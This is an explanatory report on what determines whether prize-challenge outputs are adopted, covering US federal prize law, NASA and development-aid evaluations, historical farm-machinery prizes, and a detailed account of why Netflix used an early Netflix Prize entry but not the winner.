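# Prize challenges: what determines whether their outputs are adopted in practice

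## What is a prize challenge, and when does its output count as adopted?

A prize challenge is a contest that offers a reward to whoever best meets a published goal. The sponsor pays only for results, and usually does not know in advance who will enter or what method will win. In an early example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Effective Methods across Federal Agencies*, Napoleon offered 12,000 francs in 1795 for a better way to preserve food for his army. A confectioner, Nicolas Appert, claimed the money fifteen years later for boiling food in sealed glass jars, and canneries still use the same basic technique. More recently, governments, companies and foundations have run contests for film-recommendation algorithms, driverless vehicles, spacesuit gloves and encryption methods. Few of the winning solutions have had such lasting use, and many never enter regular use,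 including some that met all the contest's requirements.

US federal agencies had run only a few pilot prize competitions before the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave all of them the power to offer prizes. In *Federal Prize Competitions*, Crawford and Wulkan (2021) counted 814 competitions between 2010 and 2020 in the archive of Challenge.gov, the government's website for such contests. The prize money totalled roughly $243 million, about 0.02 per cent of federal spending on research and development over the same years. The Federation of American Scientists gives a much higher count of more than 2,000 competitions, from over 100 agencies, by the end of fiscal 2022.

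The two figures are hard to reconcile. Crawford and Wulkan treat the archive as a sample, because agencies left some contests off the site. *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (Kempe, 2024) summarises the official report for fiscal 2021 and 2022, which lists 251 competitions with $194.4 million in purses, but agencies need not report contests that they run under other laws. Even adding those 251 to the 814 gives only about half of 2,000. It seems safe to say that agencies have run well over a thousand contests, that the money is tiny beside ordinary research spending, and that purses have grown.

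The White House science office must by law report to Congress on each contest's goals, prize money, judging methods and resources, and on how the contest advanced the agency's mission. The report does not have to include whether anyone still uses the winning entry.

### From announcement to award

*Prize competitions*, a guidance page from the US General Services Administration (GSA), describes a contest in which an agency announces a problem, participants develop and submit solutions, and the agency reviews them and pays for the best. According to GSA's *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), an algorithm contest may be open for only one to three weeks, but preparing the data and the scoring system can take another one to three months, and organisers usually check the top entries on separate data afterwards.

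The same toolkit divides the sponsor's work into five phases: preparing the challenge, developing it, conducting it, making the award, and transition, when the agency works out what to do with the solutions. Much of what matters for adoption happens in the first and last phases, which entrants see little of. For instance, an agency that hopes to buy the winning solution should consult its lawyers and contracting office before it designs the contest.

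The legal rules are fairly simple. Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, the agency must publish the subject of the contest, the rules of eligibility, the way to register, the size of the purse and the basis on which judges will pick a winner. Judges may come from outside the agency but may not have financial or family ties to an entrant. Two further provisions bear directly on adoption:

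- The agency may not announce a contest until the whole cash purse has been appropriated or promised in writing. There is no matching rule about money to put the winner into service.
- The government gains no rights in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent, although it may negotiate a licence. An agency can therefore pay a prize in full and still have no right to use what won it.

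The statute also distinguishes contests by purpose. A point-solution prize seeks an answer to a well-defined problem. An exposition prize draws attention to a range of ideas so that others can develop them, and a participation prize is meant to change what the contestants themselves do or know. A participation prize can succeed even if nobody uses the winning entry, so adoption is a fair measure mainly of point-solution prizes, whether they seek an algorithm, software, a device or a test.

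### How a challenge differs from other ways of paying

With a grant or a contract, an agency chooses an organisation first and pays it as the work proceeds, so the agency has still paid if the work fails. In a challenge, most of that risk falls on the entrants, most of whom will earn nothing. GSA's toolkit uses the economists' terms, in which grants and contracts "push" by paying for research inputs and prizes "pull" by paying for outcomes.

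A buyer can write delivery, support and maintenance into a procurement contract, whereas a prize pays for a result as it stands on the day of judging. GSA warns that a challenge may be the wrong tool for an agency that wants production units or lifecycle support from the same purchase.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* classes prizes for past work, such as the Nobel prizes, as recognition prizes: they honour an achievement and set no technical target, whereas an inducement prize sets a target that nobody has yet reached. A per-item bounty also sets a target, but it has no ranking or single winner. It is a standing offer of a set payment for each item that meets a stated standard, as when a software company pays outsiders for every security flaw they report. The buyer normally wants to use every acceptable item.

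### Sponsor, organiser, entrant, adopter

The sponsor pays for the challenge and sets its goal. The organiser runs it, the entrants compete in it, and the adopter is whoever would use the output. One body can fill several of these roles, but they are often split. In NASA's lunar lander contest, NASA supplied the prize money, the aerospace company Northrop Grumman paid most of the operating costs, and the X Prize Foundation ran the event.

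The most important distinction is between the sponsor and the adopter, who can be different groups within the same agency. An innovation office may run the contest while a separate engineering team operates the system that the winner is supposed to improve. That team may have had no say in the scoring rules. GSA's toolkit lists the "customer", the intended end user, as a separate role on the challenge team and advises sponsors to involve that person early in the design.

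### What counts as use

Adoption means regular use of a challenge's output, or of something developed directly from it, in real work. Sponsors often report success in a much wider sense. *Outcome-Driven Open Innovation at NASA* (Gustetic, Crusan and colleagues, 2015) lists seven outcomes from the agency's experience with nearly 50 challenges. The right-hand column below compares each outcome with the narrower definition of adoption.

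| Outcome on NASA's list | What has to have happened | Is it adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Research advancement | The sponsor learned something new about the problem or its possible solutions | No |
| NASA operational integration or use | NASA uses the winning solution in its operations | Yes, by the sponsor |
| External use | People or organisations outside NASA use the solution | Yes, by others |
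| Education or public outreach | Educators use the solution, or the contest raised awareness | Only where educators keep using it |
| Advance in the state of the art, or proof of concept | A demonstration showed that something was possible | No |
| Product brought to market | Competitors sell the solution or a close spin-off | Yes, once customers use it regularly |
| New aerospace vendors | Competitors formed companies that supply NASA and other customers | Only if they supply the entry or a descendant of it |

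Gustetic and colleagues report that the vast majority of NASA's successful challenges, more than 50 in a decade, produced at least one of these outcomes. That standard is low, because a contest meets it if the agency learned something from the entries or if the publicity went well. Those can be good reasons to hold a contest, but neither shows that anyone uses the winning entry.

The question "was it adopted?" can also have several true answers for the same contest. NASA's spacesuit glove challenge is marked for external use, a marketed product and new companies, but not for use by NASA itself. Netflix used methods from an early entry to its prize but did not use the grand-prize winner, so the answer depends on which output is meant. Sometimes the sponsor's own record is inconsistent. Gustetic and colleagues tick "operational integration or use" for a contest to position the space station's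 solar arrays, but their text describes it as mainly a pilot, with no concrete plan for taking the results into full operations. The answer can change over time too, since a company may need years to turn a prototype into a product, and an agency may drop a tool soon after installing it. A claim of adoption is hard to check unless it specifies who adopted which output, and when.

### The adopter's choice

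Suppose the contest is over and the winner is known. The adopter has a system already running, perhaps an old one, and must decide whether to replace or extend it. A simple condition describes the choice. Let *B* be the benefit the adopter expects from the entry over and above the existing system, *I* the cost of making the entry work inside the adopter's other systems, and *M* the cost of maintaining it for as long as it stays in use. The adopter uses the entry if

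*B* > *I* + *M*.

The comparison in *B* is with the system already running, so an entry can beat every rival in the contest and still offer the adopter almost nothing. In the solar-array contest, the winning algorithms only matched the station's existing tools on core operations but improved on them in many edge cases.

The condition does not include the purse. To see why, suppose the sponsor is also the adopter. The winning entry would save $300,000 a year for five years, so *B* is $1.5 million. Integration would cost $1.2 million and maintenance $100,000 a year, so *I* + *M* is $1.7 million over the five years.

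| | Purse of $1 million | Purse of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old system | −$1.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| Adopt the winner | −$1.2 million | −$3.2 million |
| Difference made by adopting | −$0.2 million | −$0.2 million |

The prize money is spent before anyone decides whether to adopt the output. Tripling a $1 million purse adds $2 million to the cost of both adopting and not adopting, and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the adopter is a separate body, the purse doesn't come out of its budget.

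A larger purse can still help indirectly by attracting better entries. In the example, the winner would have to save more than $340,000 a year. If an extra $2 million brought in a team that could manage this, the money would have led to adoption by raising *B*. But there are cheaper ways to make adoption worthwhile. A rule that entries must run on the adopter's existing software might cut integration costs from $1.2 million to $0.9 million, which would turn the loss into a gain of $100,000 with the same purse. A large purse is also not always necessary. Crawford and Wulkan describe a 2020 contest in which GSA offered $20,000 in total for software to review licence agreements and got three winning solutions that it was able to license. This is only one case, and a licence is not yet regular use.

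Some sponsors, however, hold back part of the prize money. In a contest on air-quality data, the Environmental Protection Agency awarded two $40,000 prizes. It paid each winner $20,000 at first and the rest a year later, after successful implementation. Because the second payment depended on implementation, it could reward the winners for putting their entries to work as well as for winning.

The condition is a simplification. Adopters have to guess at *B*, and an operator whose system must not fail may want much more than break-even before adopting an output. Some managers will also use an output because they have paid for it, whether or not it meets the condition. A very large purse might have this effect, but that would be a poor reason to offer one.

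### When the output is a test of an AI model

Most challenges ask for an algorithm, a device or an idea, but a sponsor can also ask outsiders to build a test. One example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as aiding cyberattacks or acting autonomously against its operators' wishes. AI developers use these evaluations when deciding whether and how to release a model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR use them too. These organisations are the likely adopters of an evaluation built through a contest. They already run their own tests, so *B* is the information a new one would add, and *M* includes the work of keeping it informative as models improve.

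## How often are winning entries used, and how good is the evidence?

Nobody knows what share of winning entries goes into regular use. Researchers have counted entries, patents, private investment and people reached, and a few have gone back to a contest some months after the award. No study seems to have taken a representative set of contests, waited several years and checked which outputs people still use.

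### What the reviews cover

The UK government ran into this gap when it was considering a prize for services that use customers' own data, such as their bank records. It commissioned a literature review from Challenge Works and DeepSeer, *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023). The reviewers started from earlier reviews, mainly one by Abdullah Gök of the University of Manchester that covered 19 studies. They then searched Google and Google Scholar for terms such as "challenge prize" and kept mostly to work published since 2016. They acknowledged that this was not a full systematic review and that it could repeat the blind spots of the earlier ones.

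They found few academic studies of whether prizes produce more innovation, and fewer still that showed the innovation would not have happened anyway. They knew of no rigorous experiment comparing a prize with a grant programme. They also cited a 2009 finding by the consultancy McKinsey that more than 40 per cent of prizes had no impact evaluation. They added that rigorous evidence on innovation grants is limited too.

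The review they started from, Gök's *The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (2013), has the same problem. It combined papers from Scopus, a database of academic literature, with independent assessments of particular prizes, some of which were forecasts made before the contest ran. Gök discusses only three groups of researchers under the heading of innovation performance, and none of them measured use. One measured patents, one estimated how much contestants had invested, and one asked whether prizes lead to less duplicated work than patents do. Gök does mention one winner that reached the market, Whirlpool's efficient refrigerator, but consumers took little interest in it.

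Later work has reached similar conclusions. In a revised version of the review, Gök (2016) still described the impact of prizes as "not understood". A 2026 reading list from Challenge Works says that robust evidence is lacking and that the literature relies heavily on historical case studies. This admission is more credible because Challenge Works has run more than 100 prizes and would presumably prefer to report stronger evidence.

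US federal figures do not show how often winning entries are used, because agencies do not have to report whether anyone still uses them. Challenge Works and DeepSeer cite an analysis by the consultancy Deloitte of 314 contests on Challenge.gov between 2010 and 2014. It put total spending at $64 million and the median purse at $9,500, but neither figure shows whether agencies used the winning entries.

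### Six prizes in international development

The closest thing to a follow-up study comes from foreign aid. Between 2014 and 2019, the Ideas to Impact programme, funded by the UK's Department for International Development, ran 13 prizes on problems such as sanitation and access to energy. *Rising to the Challenge* (Brown, Gould and Stott, 2020) brings together evaluations of six of them. It was written for Itad, the firm that led the programme's evaluation team.

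| Prize | Task | Expected contribution by the time of the award? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation at Scale (Nepal) | Extend climate-adaptation projects to more communities | Yes, to an extent | None beyond a judgement of prospects |
| Climate Information Prize (Kenya) | Provide climate information that farmers can use | Yes | Reported access rose from 129,215 to 515,133 people in a year |
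| Dreampipe II (28 countries eligible) | Find new ways to finance the reduction of water utilities' losses | In part | Some projects were still cutting losses nine months later |
| Sanitation Challenge for Ghana | Carry out local plans for liquid waste | Yes | None beyond a judgement of prospects |
| Global LEAP refrigerator competition (sub-Saharan Africa) | Submit off-grid refrigerators for laboratory and field tests | Yes, to an extent, with limited effect on sales | Three of seven organisations interviewed said it had influenced their products |
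| LPG Cylinder Prize (Ghana) | Find uses for old gas cylinders | No | The reform that would have supplied the cylinders did not go ahead |

All six prizes paid out, and four made the contribution that the evaluators expected by the time of the award. This is not an adoption rate of two-thirds, because the evaluators set some of the expectations themselves during the evaluations, and these expectations ranged from new partnerships to better access to information. Even if the six were a random sample of all prizes, a 95 per cent confidence interval around four out of six would run from about 22 to 96 per cent.

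The follow-up figures also need careful reading, because the evaluators returned to only two of the prizes, Dreampipe II and the Climate Information Prize, and relied more on what participants told them than they had when the prizes were awarded. The figure of half a million people in Kenya comes from the services' own counts of people with access, some of whom may never have used a service.

Another number in the same report could also be mistaken for an adoption rate, but it is a planning assumption. Before the programme began, the Department guessed that out of five prizes, two would fail, two would produce some innovation that did not "take off", and one would bring transformational change. That assumption, which the Department called conservative, implies a success rate of one in five.

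The LPG Cylinder Prize is the clearest failure of the six. The organisers expected Ghana's government to recall millions of old gas cylinders, and they wanted alternatives to melting them down. Any alternative had to be ready before the recall, so they ran the contest before the government had approved the policy. Judges gave money to seven of 39 shortlisted ideas. Existing gas suppliers then opposed the reform and it stalled, so the adopter had no cylinders to use the ideas on. The ideas were also partial solutions that still needed testing, so some might have gone unused even if the recall had happened.

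Brown and colleagues suggest that awarding a prize is a reasonable sign of success when the sponsor itself intends to use the solution. This seems too optimistic, since integration costs or intellectual property rights can still prevent the sponsor from using the winning entry.

### A hundred years of farm machinery

The best statistical evidence on prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered them for new farm machinery at its annual shows. For *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) collected the Society's records from 1839 to 1939, which cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year ahead and tested machines seriously, for example by running reapers on working farms during the harvest.

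The three economists sorted the machines, and all British patents in the same fields, into twelve technology categories. They then asked whether a category had more patents in years when the Society offered it more prizes. In simplified form, their model is

expected patents = exp(*a* × log *money* + *b* × *medals* + *controls*),

where *money* is the total cash on offer in a category that year and *medals* is the number of medals. The controls allow for lasting differences between categories, for events that affected every category in the same year, and for each category's own trend. One extra medal multiplies the expected number of patents by exp(*b*).

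The fairest test of whether the prizes increased patenting comes from 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation. It offered prizes for tillage and drainage machines, then for machines for cultivating and harvesting crops, then for machines for preparing crops and animal feed. In other years, the Society might have chosen fields where inventors were already busy, in which case prizes and patents would rise together even if the prizes had no effect. Invention in each field is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle as the rotation.

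Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents. In the rotation years, an additional medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents, and doubling the prize money with less than 1 per cent more. The medal effect was larger, at 18 per cent, for patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, although it became less certain once the model also included prize money. The economists found no sign that inventors had merely switched from other categories, but could not rule out that some had held back their work until their category's turn came.

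This is reasonable evidence that prizes can stimulate invention, but weak evidence about whether the inventions were used. A patent is a legal claim to an invention, and its owner may never sell a machine. Renewal is a little closer to evidence of use, since few people would pay £50 to protect something they thought worthless, but it still shows only that the owner had hopes for the invention, not that farmers bought it. The patent data also miss most winners, because only 22 per cent of them patented the winning invention, compared with 17 per cent of losers who patented theirs.

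The Society's entrants accounted for at most 2,682 of the 40,944 patents in the model's twelve categories. When the economists left the entrants out, the effect of medals was about the same size, though less certain for renewed patents. So the result is about how much inventing went on in a field after the Society drew attention to it, and a prize could increase that even if nobody used the winning machines.

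Later accounts have made the findings sound stronger. Challenge Works and DeepSeer state that doubling the purse raised patented innovations by over 33 per cent, and that losing contestants received more than 13,000 patents. In the 2011 paper, the increase was under 1 per cent in the rotation years, and winners and losers together received 2,682 patents. The 13,000 figure looks like a mistake, because there were 13,046 losing entries. The 33 per cent figure may also be a mistake. Challenge Works' 2026 reading list gives it as the rise in entrants when the number of awards doubled, but the 2011 paper puts that rise at 23 per cent. The economists published a journal version in 2012, and revisions may explain some of the differences.

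### Why an adoption rate is hard to produce

Calculating an adoption rate requires a list of contests and a record of what happened to each winner. At least a rough list exists for US agencies, but the records are mostly missing, because sponsors have to know who won in order to pay them but have no similar reason to find out what happened afterwards. Brown and colleagues note that evaluations of prizes tend to leave out the period after the award.

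The timing of evaluations also weakens the evidence. Two of the Ideas to Impact prizes made their final awards near the end of the programme, so the evaluators could only judge what was likely to last. In a 2019 scheme run by the British building society Nationwide, no team was ready to deploy its product at scale when the programme ran, so the evaluators could not fully assess the products' effect on users. An evaluation within a year will miss an entry that takes five years to reach regular use, and will count as adopted one that the adopter drops in year two.

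Published accounts probably also overstate the adoption rate, because successful contests are more likely to be written up than failures. As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 100 contests lead to adoption, and that sponsors and researchers publish accounts of 16 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 failures. Half of the 32 published cases are successes, so a reader who collects them all may conclude that the adoption rate is 50 per cent rather than 20. Challenge Works and DeepSeer included reports from outside academic journals partly to reduce publication bias. That helps with studies that journals rejected, but many such reports come from organisations that run prizes and have their own reasons to prefer a success.

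The historical record also contains failures when researchers look for them. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) matched several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, a different British body, with patent records and inventors' biographies for 1750 to 1850. Economists had cited this society as proof that prizes work. According to Khan, the society concluded that its efforts had been "futile" and turned to lobbying for better patent laws. For much of the period it had refused to reward patented inventions, so its poor results may be due more to that rule than to prizes in general.

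Even a complete record of use would not show what would have happened without the prize. In Ghana, most of the 15 local authorities in the sanitation contest's final made good progress with their plans. Brown and colleagues found strong evidence that the prize had prompted new approaches, but several other development projects were starting to focus on urban sanitation at the same time, so the prize's effect can't be fully separated from theirs. The same doubt applies to any adopted algorithm or device, because the adopter might have bought something similar from a supplier or built it a year later. A high adoption rate could therefore mean that prizes work well, or that sponsors tend to hold contests for things they would soon have obtained anyway.

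### Is it the design, or the need?

This matters for any claim that a particular feature of a contest leads to adoption. Even if contests with realistic tests, or with money set aside for integration, had more of their winners adopted, the design might contribute nothing. The main rival explanation is that sponsors who badly need a solution both take more care over the contest and use what comes out of it.

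The raw comparison could be misleading. Suppose, for example, that sponsors with an urgent need adopt half of their winning entries and sponsors with little need adopt a tenth, regardless of how the prize is designed.

| | Careful design | Careless design |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | 80 contests, 40 adoptions | 20 contests, 10 adoptions |
| Little need | 20 contests, 2 adoptions | 80 contests, 8 adoptions |
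| All contests | 100 contests, 42 adoptions | 100 contests, 18 adoptions |

Careful design makes no difference to the adoption rate within each row, although it appears to raise the overall rate from 18 to 42 per cent.

Researchers could better separate the effect of a contest's design from that of the adopter's need by comparing contests where the need was equally strong but the design differed. They would have to record the need before the contest, for instance by noting what the adopter already spends on the problem and when its current system must be replaced, because managers who ended up using a winner will tend to remember having needed it all along. Some design features would still be hard to separate from need. A promise to buy the winner, for example, partly reflects how much the sponsor wants it.

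The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. A government could take contests that its agencies had already approved, group them by need, and draw lots to decide which ones get a given feature, such as a test that the adopter's own engineers help to write. An outsider would then check whether the winning entries were in use after one, three and five years. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 20 to 40 per cent, the experiment would need about 80 contests with the feature and 80 without. US agencies reported more than 160 contests for fiscal 2021 and 2022 alone, though not all of them will have aimed at adoption.

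Challenge Works describes a randomised trial in which some entrants competed for a single $15,000 prize and others for the same sum split among the ten best proposals. The single prize drew more novel proposals, mainly from teams. A similar trial of adoption would need many contests, because every proposal can be scored for novelty but a contest usually yields only one adoption result. Funders may also be reluctant to pay for control groups.

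A fixed rule could serve some of the same purpose, as the Royal Agricultural Society's rotation did. If an agency required all its contests after a certain date to involve the end user in scoring, researchers could compare adoption before and after the change. Sponsors with little need would have to follow the rule too. Other things might change at the same time, so it would help to compare the results with those of agencies that had no such rule.

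If none of this is possible, researchers can at least compare two entries from the same contest. Netflix, for example, drew on an early Netflix Prize entry but did not use the grand-prize winner. Because the sponsor was the same, the difference can't be explained by some sponsors being keener than others, though Netflix's needs may have changed between the two entries.

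## Why did Netflix use an early entry but not the winning one?

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and its website suggested films to each customer using a program called Cinematch, which predicted how many stars, from one to five, the customer would give a film. Researchers had published many other prediction methods but had tested them on only a few million ratings, while Netflix had about a billion. According to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), Netflix's small research team would have needed a long time to test the alternatives on that many ratings, so the chief executive, Reed Hastings, suggested a contest.

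### How the contest worked

The rules published by Netflix (2006) allowed anyone who registered to download just over 100 million ratings, which about 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films between 1998 and 2005. Netflix replaced the customers' names with random numbers. It also gave the customer, film and date for another 2.8 million ratings but withheld the ratings themselves, which entrants had to predict.

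Netflix randomly split these pairs into two halves and did not disclose which pairs were in which half. It published scores on the "quiz" half on a public leaderboard, but kept scores on the "test" half secret and used them to decide the winner. The test half was therefore a hidden test set, one whose answers entrants never see.

The score was the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *rᵢ*)² ],

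where *N* is the number of ratings, *pᵢ* is a predicted rating and *rᵢ* is the actual one. Because the formula squares each error, missing by two stars counts as much as four misses of one star. Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test half, and the $1 million Grand Prize required a 10 per cent cut, to 0.8572. So Netflix was asking for roughly as large an improvement again as Cinematch had made over simple averages.

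Netflix also offered an annual $50,000 Progress Prize for the best entry with an error at least 1 per cent lower than the previous Progress Prize winner's. Once a team reached the Grand Prize target, all teams had 30 more days to submit entries. Winners had to hand over their source code, publish a description of their method and give Netflix a free, non-exclusive licence. This gave Netflix the right to use every winning entry, which a US agency running a prize challenge does not get automatically. But the judges only had to check that the code could have produced the predictions. They did not test how fast it ran or whether it would work in Netflix's systems.

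BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, won the first Progress Prize in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43 per cent. It won again in 2008 together with an Austrian team, BigChaos. The two then joined Pragmatic Theory to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. A Netflix e-mail that a reader posted on Slashdot shows that the merged team's submission of 26 June 2009 started the contest's final 30 days. A rival coalition, the Ensemble, also passed 10 per cent within that period. The two teams tied on the hidden test set at 10.06 per cent, and IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports that BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars because it submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

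### What Netflix took from the 2007 entry

Bell and colleagues describe the 2007 entry as a weighted combination of 107 sets of predictions, many of which came from the same few methods with different settings. It is usually described, less exactly, as a blend of 107 algorithms. A December 2007 blog post, *BellKor ensemble for recommendations*, praised the result but expressed doubt that anyone could explain such a blend or easily apply it to other recommendation problems.

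*Big & Personal*, a 2013 account by Netflix engineer Amatriain, says that the company picked out the two algorithms that performed best on their own instead of trying to use the whole blend.

One of them was matrix factorisation, which starts from averages. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, gives the example of a customer, Joe, and the film *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, the starting estimate is 3.9. Matrix factorisation then adjusts the estimate for Joe's taste. It gives each film a score on a number of factors, gives each customer a matching score for how much they like each factor, multiplies each pair of scores and adds up the results:

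prediction = average + film effect + customer effect + Σ (film score × customer score).

If *Titanic* scored 0.8 on a factor resembling romance and Joe scored −0.5, that factor would lower the estimate by 0.4, to 3.5 stars. Bell and colleagues mention models with 20 to 40 factors. The algorithm infers the factors from the ratings alone, so a factor may not match anything a person could name.

The other algorithm was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together and uses those patterns to predict missing ratings.

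Both algorithms still needed work. The contest versions could handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix by then had more than 5 billion, and they could not adapt as customers added new ratings. Netflix's engineers fixed these problems and put both algorithms into its recommendation system, where they were still predicting ratings in 2015. This is often overlooked. A reader of FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) had to point out in the comments that the first-year algorithms were still a key part of the system.

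### What the last gains cost

The 2009 winner was much larger than the early entry. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) report in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that it combined about 820 sets of predictions. Amatriain says that Netflix evaluated some of the winner's new methods, but that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

The percentages below compare each score with Cinematch's RMSE of 0.9514 on the quiz half. The RMSEs for the two prize-winning entries are calculated from their published percentages.

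| System | Sets of predictions | RMSE | Cut in Cinematch's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine alone | 1 | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorisation alone | 1 | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Both together | 2 | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| Progress Prize entry, 2007 | 107 | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| Grand Prize entry, 2009 | about 820 | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

Two algorithms provided about three-quarters of the improvement that eventually won the million dollars. The rest took two more years and some 800 more sets of predictions, and reduced the typical error by about a fortieth of a star. The 2007 entry already showed diminishing returns. *BellKor algorithm overview* (Algorithms Analyzed, 2008) quotes the team's report that 11 of the entry's 107 results were enough for an 8 per cent improvement, so the other 96 added less than half a percentage point. BellKor had spent more than 2,000 hours on that entry, and its members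 later wrote that "excellent systems can be built using just a few well-selected strategies".

The number of prediction sets is only a rough guide to engineering cost, since many were repeat runs of one program. Netflix has not published an estimate of that cost, but the details suggest it would have been high. Some models were trained on the errors of others, so engineers could not remove or update one without affecting the rest. For ten of its results, BigChaos trained 34 copies of each model, one for every computer in its cluster. Netflix would have had to keep such a system up to date while customers added millions of ratings a day.

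It was also harder to extract a useful part from the 2009 entry than from the 2007 one. Töscher and colleagues explain that in the first two years, teams mainly tried to make each algorithm accurate and then blended the results. In late 2008, BigChaos began to train each new model for what it added to the blend. The team often kept training a model after its own accuracy had peaked, which improved the blend. Koren recalls that in the final 30 days his team judged that even a novel, accurate model was unlikely to make a difference, so it concentrated on blending. This was a sensible way to win, but it produced little that Netflix could use separately.

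The 10 per cent figure also overstates what Netflix would have gained. Under the rules, entries were compared with the 2006 version of Cinematch, even if Netflix improved the system during the contest. By May 2009, according to Bell and colleagues, Netflix was testing a new version that included BellKor's discoveries. The winning entry improved on the two algorithms together by about 2.8 per cent. Netflix therefore had less to gain from adopting the final entry because it had already used the early one.

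### From posting DVDs to streaming

Amatriain's other reason is that Netflix had moved beyond predicting ratings. It began streaming films in 2007, a few months after the contest opened. When customers ordered DVDs by post, Netflix relied mainly on star ratings to tell whether they had watched a film and what they thought of it. With streaming, it could also see what people searched for and played. The purpose of recommendations changed too, because a customer choosing something to watch immediately needs a good short list more than an exact prediction of a rating.

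Amatriain gives a basic formula for ordering such a list:

score = *w₁* × popularity + *w₂* × predicted rating + *b*,

where a program learns the weights *w₁* and *w₂* and the constant *b* from what customers did in the past. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, warn that ranking by predicted rating alone can favour titles that are too obscure. Suppose that popularity runs from 0 to 1, *w₁* is 2, *w₂* is 1 and *b* is 0. A little-known documentary with a popularity of 0.1 and a predicted rating of 4.5 scores 4.7, while a popular comedy at 0.8 and 4.1 scores 5.7. Correcting either prediction by a fortieth of a star would not change their order. Netflix's real system used many more signals than these two, which left even less for a small gain in rating accuracy to do.

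Netflix later gave up star ratings. According to an article quoted in Normcore Tech, the company tested a thumbs up or down in 2016 and received 200 per cent more ratings than with stars.

The move to streaming can't be the whole explanation, because Netflix kept using the two earlier algorithms afterwards. Streaming made extra accuracy less valuable, and the size of the winning blend meant that gaining this accuracy would take a lot of engineering work. These reasons come from Netflix, which might want its decision to look sensible. But the scores in the table support the engineering argument, and they come from the contestants' own reports as well as from Netflix.

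### Would a different contest have produced a usable winner?

A different metric might have helped a little, because RMSE rewarded some work that was of little use for recommending films. Koren describes a model that accounts for how generously each customer rates, how well people like each film, how both change over time and how many films the customer rated that day. It ignores the customer's individual tastes, and Koren points out that it could not produce personalised recommendations on its own. Yet its RMSE was 0.9278, much better than Cinematch's and well below the 0.9430 needed for the first Progress Prize. It also used the number of films a customer rated on the same day, which Netflix could not know when making a recommendation.

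Large blends would probably also have done well if Netflix had instead scored entries on whether each customer's favourite films came near the top of a predicted list. Netflix could not have based the contest on what people chose to play, because it had no streaming records when it wrote the rules in 2006.

A limit on complexity looks more promising. Koren reports a blend of only four models that scored 0.8713, almost the same as the 107 sets of predictions combined in 2007. Another of his blends, with 24 models, scored 0.8664, an improvement of 8.9 per cent. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 results were enough to reach 10 per cent on the quiz half, but 11 of these were blends, and the strongest combined 1,149 small neural networks. Any limit on the number of models would therefore have had to count those inside other models.

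Netflix could more simply have limited running time and required entries to absorb new ratings as they arrived, since it had to solve much the same problems with the 2007 algorithms. With a target of 8.5 or 9 per cent, such a contest could have produced a winner much easier to install. Netflix might still have turned it down, because the four-model blend was only about 1 per cent better than the two algorithms it adopted, and the 24-model blend about 1.5 per cent better.

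If the Netflix Prize had ended after a year, or if its target had been 8 per cent, BellKor's 2007 entry would have been the overall winner. Netflix would presumably have taken the same two algorithms from it, and people would now cite the prize as an example of a sponsor using the winning entry. Koren thinks the choice of 10 per cent was partly lucky, because a slightly different figure would have made the contest either too easy or impossibly difficult. But a target of 8 per cent would have been enough for Netflix's own use.

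### The cancelled sequel

Netflix announced a second contest when it awarded the Grand Prize. It set no accuracy target and offered $500,000 each to the leaders after six and 18 months. Ortutay (2009), in *Netflix awards $1M prize to improve movie picks*, reports that the aim was to make predictions for customers who rarely or never rated films. This was arguably more useful than improving accuracy by a last fraction of a per cent for customers who rated often. Netflix planned to make the problem solvable by releasing more information about customers, including their age, sex and postcode.

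By then two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, had shown that customers in the first data set could be identified, even though Netflix had removed names and altered some of the ratings and dates. A few ratings with approximate dates are usually enough to single out one customer. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, would identify 99 per cent of customers if the dates were accurate to within two weeks. Many people also review films publicly on the Internet Movie Database, and anyone who matched one of these reviewers to a Netflix record could see everything else in it, including films the reviewer had never discussed in public.

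In December 2009 a group of customers sued Netflix, claiming that its release of customer data had broken a US law that protects video-rental records. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, also raised concerns. Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the second contest in March 2010. Releasing real customer data had let tens of thousands of people take part in the first contest, but it also prevented Netflix from holding another on the same terms.

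### Did the prize pay off anyway?

Netflix never described the prize as a failure. IEEE Spectrum quotes Hastings as saying that, given the total hours worked, "you're getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". That rate is plausible, because Netflix paid $1.1 million in prizes and Ortutay counts more than 51,000 contestants. They would have had to work only about 22 hours each, on average, to bring the rate down to a dollar. But many of those hours went into repeating others' work, or into parts of the blend that Netflix never used.

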